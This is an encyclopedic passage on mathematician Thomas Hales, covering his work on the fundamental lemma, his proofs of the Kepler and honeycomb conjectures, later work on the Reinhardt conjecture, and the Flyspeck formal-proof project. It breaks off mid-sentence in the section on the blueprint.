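# Thomas Hales: the fundamental lemma, the Kepler conjecture and formal proof

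## Career, honors and work on the fundamental lemma

Thomas Callister Hales (born June 4, 1958, in San Antonio, Texas) is an American mathematician who has worked in three fields. He began in representation theory, which studies groups by representing their elements as matrices. In discrete geometry, which deals with arrangements of points and solids, he proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal balls and the honeycomb conjecture on dividing the plane into cells of equal area with the least perimeter. He turned to his third field, formal proof, because referees had trouble checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture. In a formal proof, a checker, in practice a computer, has traced every logical step back to the axioms. People or AI systems write formal proofs in software called proof assistants, such as HOL Light, Isabelle and Lean, which also check the proofs. Hales led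 Flyspeck, the project that completed a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014.

### Education and posts

Hales earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Stanford and then took Part III of the Mathematical Tripos, Cambridge's one-year graduate course, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Mellon Professor Selected as Inaugural Fellow of American Mathematical Society*. He entered Princeton in fall 1983. In *Reminiscences by a Student of Langlands*, Hales (2019) recalls going to the nearby Institute for Advanced Study once or twice a week from his first days there. By the following spring, his adviser was the Institute's Robert Langlands, the Canadian mathematician whose conjectures tie number theory to representation theory. Langlands's interests were already moving to percolation theory, and Hales was his last doctoral student in the Langlands program for decades. Hales says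 those years taught him to stay with a problem for a long time, a skill that carried over to his later large projects. He took his PhD in 1986 with the thesis "The Subregular Germ of Orbital Integrals".

He then went to the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) in Berkeley. A seminar list in his lecture slides, *Langlands Program and the Fundamental Lemma* (Hales 2014), lists him as speaking there on orbital integrals on October 2, 1986. He was an assistant professor at Harvard in 1988 and also held a post at the University of Chicago. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Thomas Hales* lists two memberships, from September 1989 to August 1990 and from September 1994 to April 1995. The second came during his time at the University of Michigan, where he had worked since 1993.

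The University of Pittsburgh's own pages indicate that Hales moved there in 2001, though some biographies give 2002. The University Times' *It's the way things stack up* (2001), published that November, reported that Pitt had recruited him "this fall" as Mellon Professor. Hales said he was drawn by the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, the computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and a mathematics department that was expanding into pure mathematics. He held the chair until he retired on May 1, 2025, according to the university's *By the Numbers 2025* (2025), and was the department's undergraduate director in his last academic year.

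### Honors

Hales spoke by invitation at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2002. The prizes began the next year.

| Year | Honor | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | Chauvenet Prize, Mathematical Association of America | The expository article "Cannonballs and Honeycombs" (2000) |
| 2004 | R. E. Moore Prize | The Kepler proof's use of interval arithmetic (computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds) |
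| 2007 | David P. Robbins Prize, American Mathematical Society | "A proof of the Kepler conjecture" (2005) |
| 2008 | Lester R. Ford Award, Mathematical Association of America | The article "The Jordan Curve Theorem, Formally and Informally" (2007) |
| 2009 | Fulkerson Prize, Mathematical Programming Society and American Mathematical Society | "A proof of the Kepler conjecture" (2005) |
| 2013 | Inaugural class of Fellows, American Mathematical Society (announced in 2012) | The Kepler proof |
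| 2019 | Tarski Lectures, Berkeley | Three lectures, on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, formalizing mathematics, and integration and logic |
| 2020 | Senior Berwick Prize, London Mathematical Society | Probably the book *Dense Sphere Packings* (2012) |

The last entry is an inference. The London Mathematical Society reserves the Senior Berwick Prize for research it has published itself, and Hales's book on the Kepler proof appeared in its lecture-note series. The Robbins Prize is better documented. The Pitt Chronicle's *Pitt Mathematician Nets Award for Cracking a 400-year-old Problem* reports that Hales shared it with Samuel Ferguson, his former graduate student and coauthor of part of the paper, and that they were its first recipients.

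None of these honors is for representation theory, where Hales spent his first decade of research. He worked mainly on one problem there, the fundamental lemma.

### What the fundamental lemma is

In the late 1960s Langlands launched a program to use representation theory to understand large parts of number theory. Much of it concerns L-functions, which combine arithmetic data from each prime into a function of a complex variable; Riemann's zeta function is the simplest. Some L-functions come from arithmetic, for instance counting the solutions of an equation modulo each prime. Others come from automorphic representations, which belong to analysis and are highly symmetric. In *The Work of Ngô Bao Châu*, Hales (2010) reduces the program to two aims: to show that the L-functions of number theory are automorphic, and that automorphic L-functions have good analytic properties. Andrew Wiles proved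 Fermat's Last Theorem by achieving the first aim for a large class of elliptic curves.

The main tool for the first aim is the trace formula, which is easiest to understand for a finite group. Two elements x and y of a group are conjugate if y = g⁻¹xg for some g in the group. The functions that are constant on each class of conjugate elements have two natural bases. One contains, for each class, the function that is 1 on that class and 0 elsewhere. The other contains the characters, which are the traces of the group's irreducible representations. Any function that is constant on classes therefore has two expansions, and a trace formula sets them equal. Mathematicians call the expansion over classes the geometric side and the expansion over characters the spectral side.

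For the infinite groups of the Langlands program, a conjugacy class contributes an orbital integral to the geometric side of the trace formula. This is the integral of f(g⁻¹γg) over all the conjugates of a fixed element γ, where f is a test function. The L-functions appear on the spectral side. To relate the representations of two groups, mathematicians match the geometric sides of their trace formulas and deduce an identity between the spectral sides.

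Conjugacy depends on which matrices one allows for g, which complicates the matching. In SL(2), the group of two-by-two matrices with determinant 1, a clockwise and a counterclockwise rotation through the same angle are conjugate if g may have complex entries. They are not conjugate within the real group, because every real matrix that turns one into the other has negative determinant. Elements that become conjugate over the larger field are called stably conjugate, so here one stable class splits into two ordinary ones. One can add or subtract the orbital integrals of these two classes. In general, a κ-orbital integral is the sum of the integrals for each class, weighted by roots of unity that a character κ (kappa) determines. When all the weights are 1, it is a stable orbital integral.

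Jean-Pierre Labesse and Langlands noticed that for SL(2) the signed combinations behave like objects on a smaller group. Hales (2011), in *The fundamental lemma and the Hitchin fibration [after Ngô Bao Châu]* illustrates this with two infinite-dimensional representations of the real group SL(2). On a rotation through the angle θ, the difference of their characters is a fraction with numerator e^{i(n−1)θ} + e^{−i(n−1)θ}, where n is a whole number that labels the pair. This numerator is the character of a two-dimensional representation of the one-dimensional group of rotations.

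The smaller group is called an endoscopic group, H, of the original group G. The character κ singles out some of the roots of G (the vectors that encode its structure), and H is the group built from those roots. H and G are related only through their dual groups, in which long and short roots change places, so H need not be a subgroup of G. This indirect relationship is a large part of the difficulty. Endoscopic groups are still simple to describe for unitary groups, where the main endoscopic groups of U(n) are the products U(n₁) × U(n₂) with n₁ + n₂ = n.

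The fundamental lemma equates a κ-orbital integral on G with a stable orbital integral on H. In the simplified form that Ngô Bảo Châu eventually proved, it reads

$$\mathbf{O}_{\kappa}(\nu(a)) = q^{\,r(a)}\,\mathbf{SO}_{H}(a).$$

The setting is a local field, either a p-adic field (the completion of the rational numbers with respect to a prime p, or a finite extension of that completion) or a field of Laurent series over a finite field. The matrices lie in the Lie algebras of G and H, the linear spaces that approximate the groups near the identity.

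- The symbol a stands for a characteristic polynomial on H, and ν(a) for the corresponding one on G. If H consists of pairs of two-by-two blocks inside the four-by-four matrices, then a is a pair of quadratics and ν(a) is their product.
- **O**_κ(ν(a)) is the κ-weighted sum of orbital integrals over the conjugacy classes in G with characteristic polynomial ν(a). The function integrated is 1 on matrices whose entries are integers of the field and 0 on all others.
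- **SO**_H(a) is the analogous sum on H with every weight equal to 1.
- The number q is the size of the residue field, the finite field left when one reduces the integers of the local field modulo its prime.
- The exponent r(a) is a whole number that measures how close the factors come to sharing a root. For the pair of quadratics it is the power of the prime that divides their resultant.

Since the function takes only the values 0 and 1, each integral reduces to a count. The left side is a count weighted by signs or other roots of unity, and many of its terms cancel. The right side is an unweighted count on a smaller group, times a power of q.

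The fundamental lemma is needed to stabilize the trace formula. Stabilization groups the terms of the geometric side by stable class, rewrites them as κ-orbital integrals, and replaces each of these with a stable orbital integral on an endoscopic group. The replacement is valid only if the fundamental lemma holds. Langlands conjectured the identities in lectures in Paris in 1980 and later made them precise with Diana Shelstad. He thought a "purely combinatorial statement" of this kind would have to be provable by straightforward analysis, according to a remark quoted in Nadler's *The Geometric Nature of the Fundamental Lemma* (2010). In *A Statement of the Fundamental Lemma*, Hales (2003) called the lemma "a conjecture with a misleading name" and described the lack of a proof as a serious impediment to the field.

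### Hales's papers on the lemma

Langlands gave Hales a related problem, known as transfer, which is to determine whether every test function on G has a matching test function on H, one whose stable orbital integrals match the κ-orbital integrals of the first. The fundamental lemma is sharper, since it specifies the matching function in the most basic case. Hales studied transfer using Jun-ichi Igusa's methods for integrals over p-adic manifolds. Near the identity of the group, an orbital integral is a finite sum with one term for each class of unipotent elements (those whose eigenvalues are all 1). Only the coefficients, called germs, depend on γ. The germs of the largest unipotent class and of the identity are comparatively easy. Hales's thesis is about the subregular class, the one just below the largest.

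Langlands and Shelstad soon used the same approach for three-by-three groups. In *Orbital Integrals on Forms of SL(3), II* (1989), they admitted that doubts about the method were justified because it had settled so few cases, but added that in Hales's hands it was proving "a powerful and suggestive technique". They also credited him with the idea of choosing a test function that vanishes on the unipotent classes that would otherwise interfere with the one under study, which spared them a step in the geometry.

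A calculation Hales published in 1994 was an early sign that the lemma was not really combinatorial. For so(5) and sp(4), the Lie algebras of the orthogonal group in five dimensions and the symplectic group in four, he found stable orbital integrals of the form A(q) + B(q)·N, where A and B are rational functions and N is the number of points on an elliptic curve over the field with q elements. The matching integral on the other algebra gave the same expression with a different elliptic curve. To prove the two integrals equal, Hales had to find an isogeny, a map between the two curves that guarantees they have the same number of points. Hyperelliptic curves appear in the same way in higher dimensions.

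His 1995 paper on reduction to unit elements showed that over p-adic fields it is enough to prove the lemma for one function, the unit element of the Hecke algebra, and only when the residue characteristic p is large. Langlands had stated the lemma for every function in this algebra, which consists of the compactly supported functions on G that are unchanged by multiplication on either side by a certain maximal compact subgroup. Hales compared trace formulas to show that if the lemma failed, there would be a nonzero linear functional of a particular form on the Hecke algebra. A separate local argument shows that no such functional exists.

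Hales's proof of the lemma for Sp(4), the group of four-by-four symplectic matrices, followed in 1997 and was one of a handful of cases proved completely. When he surveyed the field in 2003, the only general family with an unconditional proof was SL(n), for which Jean-Loup Waldspurger had proved the lemma. Gérard Laumon had a proof for the unitary groups, but it depended on an unproved purity conjecture.

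His last research contribution on the lemma was a way to transfer it from one kind of field to another. The geometric methods of the 2000s worked only over Laurent series fields, while the applications to number theory mostly concern p-adic fields. Raf Cluckers and François Loeser had a general theorem, in the tradition of the Ax–Kochen–Ershov principle of mathematical logic, that transfers identities between integrals from one kind of field to the other. It applies to integrals whose ingredients can all be defined in a certain formal language, with separate variables for the field, its residue field and the integers. Cluckers, Hales and Loeser (2007) devoted most of *Transfer Principle for the Fundamental Lemma* to checking that everything in the lemma can be defined in this language. A proof for one collection of fields therefore gives a proof for the other.

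The result comes with a restriction on p. In *Transfer to characteristic zero*, Gordon (2010) applied it to a different fundamental lemma and proved that lemma only for residue characteristics above some computable constant. The restriction matters little for the original lemma, since Hales's 1995 theorem covers the small primes. Waldspurger had reached the p-adic case independently, by a method more specific to these integrals and with better control of the bound.

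### Ngô's proof and Hales's part in it

In *Le lemme fondamental pour les algèbres de Lie* (2008), Ngô proved the identity for every reductive group and each of its endoscopic groups. Reductive groups include all the matrix groups mentioned so far. He worked with Lie algebras over Laurent series fields, under the mild condition that the characteristic does not divide the order of the Weyl group (the finite symmetry group of the roots). He also proved Waldspurger's "nonstandard" variant, which is needed for the twisted forms of the lemma. Waldspurger's theorems extend the result to p-adic fields and from Lie algebras to groups. Hales had proved the identity itself only for groups of small rank. His general theorems were conditional: if the lemma holds in one setting, it holds in another.

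Ngô's central idea was to study the integrals together. He let the matrix vary along an algebraic curve over a finite field, which gives a vector bundle with a varying endomorphism. The map from each such pair to its characteristic polynomial is the Hitchin fibration, which Nigel Hitchin had introduced in 1987 for integrable systems. The number of points in a fiber, suitably weighted, is a product of local counts, one for each point of the curve, and these counts are orbital integrals.

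For most characteristic polynomials the geometry is simple enough that Ngô could verify the identity by direct calculation. He then extended it to the rest by continuity, much as a polynomial with repeated roots is a limit of polynomials with distinct ones. Justifying this step was hard, because the cohomology of the fibers might have had components supported entirely over the remaining polynomials, which the calculation would not detect. His support theorem rules this out on a large enough part of the base. To deduce the identity for a given local integral, he chose a global polynomial that approximates the given one at a single point of the curve and for which the local identities are already known at all other points. Canceling the known factors in the resulting product identity leaves the desired local identity.

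Ngô's paper gives little support to the claim, made in several accounts of Hales's career, that many of Hales's ideas went into this proof. The introduction mentions Hales once, alongside Schröder and Weissauer, for settling cases connected with Sp(4) by explicit calculation. The bibliography lists two of his papers, the one on Sp(4) and the expository statement of the lemma. In the acknowledgments, Ngô thanks Robert Kottwitz and Laumon for teaching him the subject, Mark Goresky for an argument that acted as a catalyst, and some thirty other people, but not Hales. Ngô cites an example by Joseph Bernstein and David Kazhdan for the hyperelliptic curves inside orbital integrals. Hales does not make the claim either. In his 2010 account, he names six people besides Ngô for fundamental contributions that led up to the proof or extended it, but not himself.

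Hales's 1995 reduction is one of the theorems that connect what Ngô proved to what Langlands had conjectured, and the 2007 transfer principle gives a second way to prove one step in that connection. Ngô's proof of the nonstandard lemma also uses the fact that isogenous abelian varieties over a finite field have equally many points. Hales had needed the same fact, for elliptic curves, in his work on so(5) and sp(4). This similarity is not evidence that Ngô borrowed from Hales, and the ideas that made the general proof possible, the Hitchin fibration and the support theorem, did not come from Hales.

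After 2008 Hales mainly explained Ngô's proof to other mathematicians. Ngô received the Fields Medal in August 2010, and Hales wrote an account of the work for a general mathematical audience. In April 2011 he presented the proof at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, where mathematicians lecture on important results by others. The text, published as *The fundamental lemma and the Hitchin fibration* (Hales 2012), is 31 pages long. Langlands had guessed that a truly accessible exposition would need close to 700. One of the consequences Hales picked out can be stated without any theory. Let n_p be the number of ways to write a prime p as a sum of twelve squares. Then (n_p − 8(p⁵ + 1)) / (32p^{5/2}) always lies between −1 and 1, and as p runs over the primes its values follow a semicircular distribution.

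Research on the lemma has since returned to p-adic integrals, the subject Hales started with. In *Mirror symmetry for Higgs bundles and the fundamental lemma*, Groechenig describes how p-adic integration gives a new perspective on the cohomological statement from which Ngô derived the lemma. According to Hales, the lemma now expresses the fact that certain dual abelian varieties have the same p-adic volume.

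By then Hales had long since moved on to other problems. Orbital integrals were his main research interest for ten years, part of which he remembers as a "winter" for the Langlands program, when both insiders and outsiders were disenchanted with its slow progress. Langlands used to baffle audiences expecting automorphic representations by lecturing on percolation, and Hales says he claimed the same freedom for himself. He began thinking about Kepler's problem in 1988 and, according to the University Times, gave it his full attention from 1994.

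## The Kepler and honeycomb proofs

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls in three-dimensional space is denser than the face-centered cubic packing, the arrangement grocers use to stack oranges. Density is the fraction of space that the balls fill, measured as a limit over larger and larger regions. The astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted the conjecture in a 1611 essay. He had become interested in packings through letters from the English mathematician Thomas Harriot, whom Walter Raleigh had asked for formulas to count stacked cannonballs.

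A single cube of the packing is enough to find its density. Put a ball of radius r at each corner of the cube and at the center of each face. The balls touch along the diagonals of the faces, so each diagonal has length 4r and the side of the cube is 4r/√2 = 2√2·r. The cube contains an eighth of each of the eight corner balls and half of each of the six face balls, which makes four balls in all. The density is therefore

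$$\frac{4\cdot\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3}{(2\sqrt2\,r)^3}=\frac{16\pi/3}{16\sqrt2}=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}}\approx 0.7405.$$

The hexagonal close packing, which stacks the same layers in a different order, is equally dense, and removing a million balls from either packing doesn't change its density. The conjecture is only that no packing is denser. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved it in 1831 for lattice packings, in which the balls' centers form a regular grid. Irregular packings were the hard part because they have infinitely many degrees of freedom. The best upper bound on density before Hales's proof was 0.7731, which Douglas Muder obtained in 1993.

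### Fejes Tóth's plan and Hsiang's claim

One way to bound the density is to divide space into Voronoi cells, one for each ball. A ball's cell consists of the points closer to its center than to any other ball's center. For balls of radius 1, every cell in the face-centered cubic packing has volume √32 ≈ 5.657, and dividing the ball's volume 4π/3 by √32 gives π/√18 again. The conjecture would follow if no packing had a smaller cell, but twelve neighbors can surround a ball so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron of volume about 5.55, for a density of 0.755 within the cell. Regular dodecahedra do not fill space, so larger cells must lie nearby, and a proof has to show that they make up for the small ones.

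In 1953 the Hungarian geometer László Fejes Tóth proposed taking weighted averages of the volumes of up to 13 neighboring cells. The conjecture follows if a particular average, which depends on only finitely many variables, never falls below √32. He later suggested that computers might find the minimum. Hales (1998), in *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*, points out that neither this plan nor his own reduced the conjecture to a finite problem in advance. If one of the finite problems had had an unexpected maximum, the plan would have failed and left the conjecture open.

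Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley announced a proof in 1990 that extended Fejes Tóth's approach, and published it in 1993. Hales set out his objections in the *Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1994. Hsiang replied there the next year and has stood by his proof. Hales's overview quotes several specialists, including Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, who thought that "the greater part of the work has yet to be done", and Muder, who reported a consensus that "no one buys it". Hales was a party to the dispute and chose the quotations, but later writers agree with him. *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) describes Hsiang's proof as still considered incomplete.

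### How the 1998 proof works

Hales first divided space into Delaunay simplices, tetrahedra with corners at the centers of neighboring balls. This gave him the first proof that the two close packings are locally optimal, but the technical complications soon became overwhelming and he put the program aside. In 1994 he started again with a hybrid of Delaunay simplices and Voronoi cells. He set out the new program and took its first step in *Sphere Packings I*. He and his student Ferguson later worked out the final form of the decomposition.

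**From local to global.** Take balls of radius 1 and add more until no further ball fits, which cannot lower the density. Let Ω(v) be the Voronoi cell around the center v. Hales looks for a correction a(v) that satisfies

$$\sqrt{32}\ \le\ \mathrm{vol}(\Omega(v))+a(v)$$

at every center. The corrections in effect lend volume from large cells to small ones. Their sum over the centers in a region of radius R must grow no faster than R². Since the volume of the region grows as R³, the corrections disappear in the limit, and the inequality gives the bound π/√18.

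**The score.** The correction at v comes from a geometric object around v, the decomposition star, which depends only on the centers within distance 4 of v. Finding the worst star is therefore a problem in finitely many variables, nearly 150 of them. Hales gives each star a score σ. Rearranging the formula in Hales's *The Kepler Conjecture*, the last paper of the series, gives

$$\sigma = 4\left(\tfrac{4\pi}{3}-\delta_{oct}\,\bigl(\mathrm{vol}(\Omega(v))+a(v)\bigr)\right).$$

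Here δ_oct ≈ 0.721 is the fraction of a regular octahedron of edge 2 filled by unit balls centered at its corners. A high score means a tightly packed neighborhood. Scores are measured in points, where 1 pt ≈ 0.0554 is the contribution of a regular tetrahedron of edge 2. A regular octahedron contributes nothing. In the face-centered cubic packing, eight tetrahedra and six octahedra meet at each ball, so each star scores 8 pt, the score at which the corrected volume is exactly √32. The Kepler conjecture follows if no star scores more than 8 pt.

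**The list of graphs.** Suppose that some star does score more. Hales projects the centers within distance 2.51 of the central one onto a sphere and joins those that are close together. He proves that the resulting planar graph must be "tame", meaning that it meets seven conditions. For example, every face has between three and eight sides, and no vertex lies on more than six faces. The last condition gives each face a weight, which is at least 2.378 for a quadrilateral, 4.896 for a pentagon and 7.414 for a hexagon, and requires the total to stay below 14.8. Two hexagons weigh at least 14.828, so no tame graph contains two. A computer program builds up graphs one face at a time, in every possible way, and abandons a partial graph once it can no longer become tame, which leaves about 5,000 graphs.

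For each graph, finding the highest score of any star with that graph is a nonlinear problem. Hales replaces it with a linear program, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The variables include the angles and the scores of individual faces. The inequalities hold for every real star but also allow combinations that no real star has, so the linear maximum is at least as high as the true one. If it is below 8 pt, no counterexample has that graph. Otherwise, Hales splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately, a method called branch and bound. A typical linear program in the proof has 100 to 200 variables and 1,000 to 2,000 constraints, and the proof uses nearly 100,000 of these programs. General bounds cut the 5,000 graphs to under 100. Hales taped these across the chalkboard in his office and ripped them down one by one, as Pobojewski (1998)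 reported in *Hales solves oldest problem in discrete geometry*.

This method could not settle three of the graphs. Two belong to the face-centered cubic and hexagonal close packings, whose stars score exactly 8 pt, and Hales proved that any deformation of these stars lowers the score. The third comes from a ball with one neighbor at each pole and two aligned rings of five between them. This "pentagonal prism" has ten triangles, compared with eight in the close packings. In every formulation Hales tried, it was either a counterexample or very nearly one. Ferguson proved in his thesis that it scores less than 8 pt.

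The linear programs are valid only if their inequalities hold for the nonlinear geometry of the stars. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, and a rounding error could make a false inequality look true. Interval arithmetic avoids this by replacing each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. To prove an inequality, the program divides the range of the variables into small boxes and bounds the function on each box. Where a bound is too weak, it divides the box again. Ferguson wrote much of the code and returned to Ann Arbor for the last three months of the project to verify many of these inequalities.

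Hales and Ferguson designed the decomposition and the score by hand, and also worked out by hand the step from scores to density and much of the geometry that leads from a counterexample to a tame graph. Computers classified the graphs, solved the linear programs and proved the inequalities. But the geometric arguments also rely on computed inequalities throughout, and Hales wrote that nearly every aspect of the proof depended on computer verification. The text came to about 250 pages, and the code and data to about three gigabytes.

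### The refereeing

Hales announced the proof on August 9, 1998, in an email that his lecture slides *Formal Abstracts* reproduce. He called the results preliminary, since nobody had refereed them, but correct and complete to the best of his knowledge. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked him to submit the work. MacPherson appointed twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth, while most journals use one to three.

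According to Szpiro (2006), in *Proving the Proof*, the referees held seminars that ran for whole academic years. They could not inspect all the code with its inputs and outputs, so they checked for consistency, reconstructed the thinking behind each step and studied the programs' assumptions and logic. Szpiro dates their verdict to July 2002, though some accounts give 2003. They had found no errors and were 99 percent certain that the proof was sound, but they could not certify it. MacPherson wrote to Hales that they had "run out of energy" and wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have helped. The submission consisted of five papers whose notation and definitions did not quite agree, and Hales and Ferguson had declined to spend another year rewriting it.

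Hales says more bluntly in his slides that the referees gave up in the fourth year, did not check the code and only spot-checked the text. The 99 percent figure was thus the judgment of experts who thought the proof was probably right but had not verified the calculations it rests on.

The *Annals* published an abridged version of the proof in 2005, and the full proof appeared in 2006 as six papers in a special issue of *Discrete & Computational Geometry*. Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), which reprints these papers, says the peer review took eight years. Hales had begun Flyspeck long before the review ended, to get the certainty that the referees could not give him.

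### The honeycomb theorem

In 1999, while the referees were checking his Kepler proof, Hales proved a much older conjecture with almost no help from a computer. The honeycomb theorem states that any division of the plane into cells of equal area has at least as much wall per cell, on average, as the regular hexagonal honeycomb. The Roman writer Varro mentioned the idea around 36 BC. Interest revived in 1994, when Denis Weaire and Robert Phelan found a better way to divide space into cells of equal volume than the one Lord Kelvin had proposed, which made the two-dimensional case seem less certain. Weaire encouraged Hales to work on it because, "given its celebrated history, it seems worth a try".

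A regular polygon with N sides and area 1 has perimeter 2√(N tan(π/N)). Two cells share each wall, so the wall length per cell is half of that:

| Tile of area 1 | Wall length per cell |
| --- | --- |
| Regular hexagon | 12^(1/4) ≈ 1.861 |
| Square | 2 |
| Equilateral triangle | ≈ 2.280 |

Pappus of Alexandria compared only these three. In 1943 László Fejes Tóth proved the theorem for convex cells, but this assumption removes most of the difficulty. A wall that bulges out of one cell dents its neighbor, so if every cell is convex, every wall is straight. The harder cases have curved walls, because circular arcs enclose area efficiently. A cell that bulges on all sides can enclose area 1 with a half-perimeter near √π ≈ 1.772, which is less than a hexagon needs. Its neighbors then need more, so a proof cannot simply show that each cell needs as much wall as a hexagon.

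Unequal cells add a further difficulty, even though the theorem is about equal ones. To work with finitely many cells, one has to cut a piece out of the infinite pattern, and the cut leaves fragments of less than full area. Hales (2000), in *The Honeycomb Conjecture*, therefore proves a version for cells of different areas and counts no cell's area as more than 1. He wraps the finite cluster onto a flat torus (a parallelogram with opposite sides glued together), which has no boundary. The central step is his hexagonal isoperimetric inequality for a single cell P:

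$$L(P)\ \ge\ 2\sqrt[4]{12}\;\alpha(P)\;-\;\sqrt[4]{12}\;T(P)\;-\;0.0505\,(N(P)-6).$$

L is the perimeter, α is the area capped at 1, and N is the number of walls. T measures how far the cell bulges. It is the sum of the areas between each wall and the straight chord joining its ends, counted as positive where the wall bulges outward and negative where it bends inward. A bulging cell may therefore have a shorter perimeter than a hexagon, but T limits how much shorter.

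Hales then adds the inequality over all the cells on the torus. Each wall contributes to T twice with opposite signs, once for each of its two cells, so the T terms cancel. Three walls meet at each corner, so Euler's formula for the torus implies that the cells have exactly six walls on average, and the terms with N − 6 cancel. The perimeters add up to twice the total wall length. The total wall length is therefore at least 12^(1/4) times the total counted area, with equality only if every cell is a regular hexagon of area 1.

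The inequality fails for some extreme shapes, which Hales handles separately. One is a three-sided cell with deeply dented walls, so T counts each bulge or dent as at most 1/2. Another is a tiny cell with few walls. Hales "pops" such a cell by deleting the walls it shares with one neighbor, which reduces the total wall length by more than enough to offset the lost area.

This proof needed no large computation because the inequality concerns one closed curve at a time. Hales can replace every wall with a circular arc and then bound the perimeter from below with a few explicit formulas in N, α and the total bulge. Checking them mostly means evaluating a function at the ends of an interval. Only cells with six or seven walls and area between 0.996 and 1 need finer estimates. For most of these he uses a new lower bound on the perimeter of a polygon with bulging sides. Morgan (2008), in *Hales's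 Chordal Isoperimetric Inequality*, later doubled the amount of bulge this bound allows, which is the best possible. For six-walled cells with a chord of length at least 1, Hales computes 61 constants, all at least 0.02. In the Kepler problem, he found no comparable inequality that would treat a ball's neighbors one at a time.

### The dodecahedral, Mahler and Reinhardt conjectures

In the early 1940s, Fejes Tóth also conjectured that the regular dodecahedron is the smallest possible Voronoi cell in a packing of equal balls. Hales and Sean McLaughlin, then an undergraduate, proved this in 1998 with the same strategy and similarly heavy computation. Their paper appeared in 2010. The result does not follow from the Kepler conjecture, which sets a minimum only for the average cell volume and allows individual cells to be smaller.

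Hales later worked on the opposite problem of finding the shape that packs worst. The candidates are convex, centrally symmetric regions of the plane, each in its densest lattice packing. Circles fill about 0.9069 of the plane. In 1934 Karl Reinhardt found a shape that fills less, a regular octagon with each corner rounded off by an arc of a hyperbola, and conjectured that this smoothed octagon is the worst. Kurt Mahler, who came to the same shape in the 1940s, made the weaker conjecture that the worst shape is some smoothed polygon, with a boundary of finitely many straight and hyperbolic pieces.

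Hales (2017), in *The Reinhardt Conjecture as an Optimal Control Problem*, recast the question as a problem in optimal control, in which a control that varies over time traces the boundary of the shape. Holding the control at one of three extreme settings produces one arc of a smoothed polygon. Mahler's conjecture then says that the best control switches between these settings only finitely many times. In *Packings of Smoothed Polygons* (2024), Hales and Koundinya Vajjha proved this by ruling out infinitely many switches in a finite time. Their theorem did not settle Reinhardt's conjecture, because it gave no limit on the number of arcs and so left infinitely many possible polygons to exclude.

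Xue proved Reinhardt's conjecture in November 2026 in *A proof of the Reinhardt conjecture* (Xue, 2026). The proof starts from the Hales–Vajjha theorem and shows that each stretch of thirteen consecutive arcs adds at least a fixed amount to the area, so there are fewer than 2^165 arcs. Sharper estimates lower the limit to 21 and leave 1,355 possible switching patterns. Exact arithmetic eliminates all but 21 of these patterns, further geometry leaves six, and rigorous computation excludes those six. The smoothed octagon is therefore the worst shape for packing, with density (8 − 4√2 − ln 2)/(2√2 − 1) ≈ 0.9024, and only its images under invertible linear maps and translations match it. Xue, who learned of the problem from Hales and Chuanming Zong in seminars around 2015, credits ChatGPT models with exploring the local estimates and proving the last six cases.

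MathWorld's *Smoothed Octagon* lists a second proof, by Vu-Le, which AI systems developed and wrote in Lean. It also lists a synthesis, "Streamlining Three Recent Proofs of the Reinhardt Conjecture", which Hales posted on November 25, 2026. In the posting, Hales credits AI systems with both the argument and the manuscript.

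## Flyspeck: the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture

In January 2003 the referees still could not certify Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. That month, at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Baltimore, he announced a project to give a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2022), a critical look back at the project, Hales admits that he began it out of frustration, "in an effort to bypass the referees". He also expected formal proof to become central to mathematics.

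Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow in Munich finished the first part, the classification of the tame graphs, in 2006. Major work on the written part of the proof began in 2008, when the US National Science Foundation funded it and a group in Hanoi joined. A 2009 conference at Hanoi's Institute of Mathematics turned Flyspeck into a large international collaboration. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) judged the project about half complete and estimated that it would take about 20 work-years in total. Hales gives the same figure for the finished project, which runs to about 500,000 lines. The team completed the proof in August 2014. The official account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), has 22 authors and appeared in *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* in 2017.

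### How a small kernel checks a large proof

Most of Flyspeck is written in HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant. Its logic has three axioms: infinity (an infinite set exists), extensionality (two functions are equal if they agree on every input), and choice. It also has ten basic rules of inference, one of which derives a = c from a = b and b = c.

HOL Light is written in OCaml, a language in which every piece of data has a type. Theorems have their own type, and only the kernel, a few hundred lines of code that apply the ten rules, can create data of that type. Users can write programs of any complexity to search for proofs. A bug in such a program may make the search fail or lead it to an unwanted theorem, but it can't produce a false one, because every step has to pass through the kernel.

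Trust in the proof therefore depends on those few hundred lines rather than the half million built on them. Specialists have examined the kernel closely, and Harrison has formally verified its correctness. Hales and colleagues consider a HOL Light proof more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than a refereed one. This is their expert judgment and has not been measured, but the kernel is short enough for one person to read, and the referees of the 1998 proof had nothing comparable.

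### The blueprint

Before a proof assistant can check a proof, somebody has to spell out each definition, hypothesis and omitted argument, including steps that a person would find obvious from a picture. Hales divides people who do this into "scribes", who copy the original proof faithfully, and "revisionists", who overhaul it, and he counts himself among the revisionists. Each week he asked whether revising the mathematics or formalizing it would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end the answer was revising.

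His first attempts made the text much longer, largely because the decomposition stars of the 1998 proof were so complicated to define exactly. One draft reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced another way to divide space around a packing, with simpler rules. Hales adopted it, which shortened the text to about 300 pages but required more cases and longer computations. He published the text in 2012 as *Dense Sphere Packings*, subtitled "a blueprint for formal proofs".

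The new partition also gives the finite problem a simpler form. Take a ball of radius 1 centered at the origin, and consider the other centers v at distances between 2 and 2.52 from it. The blueprint has to show that

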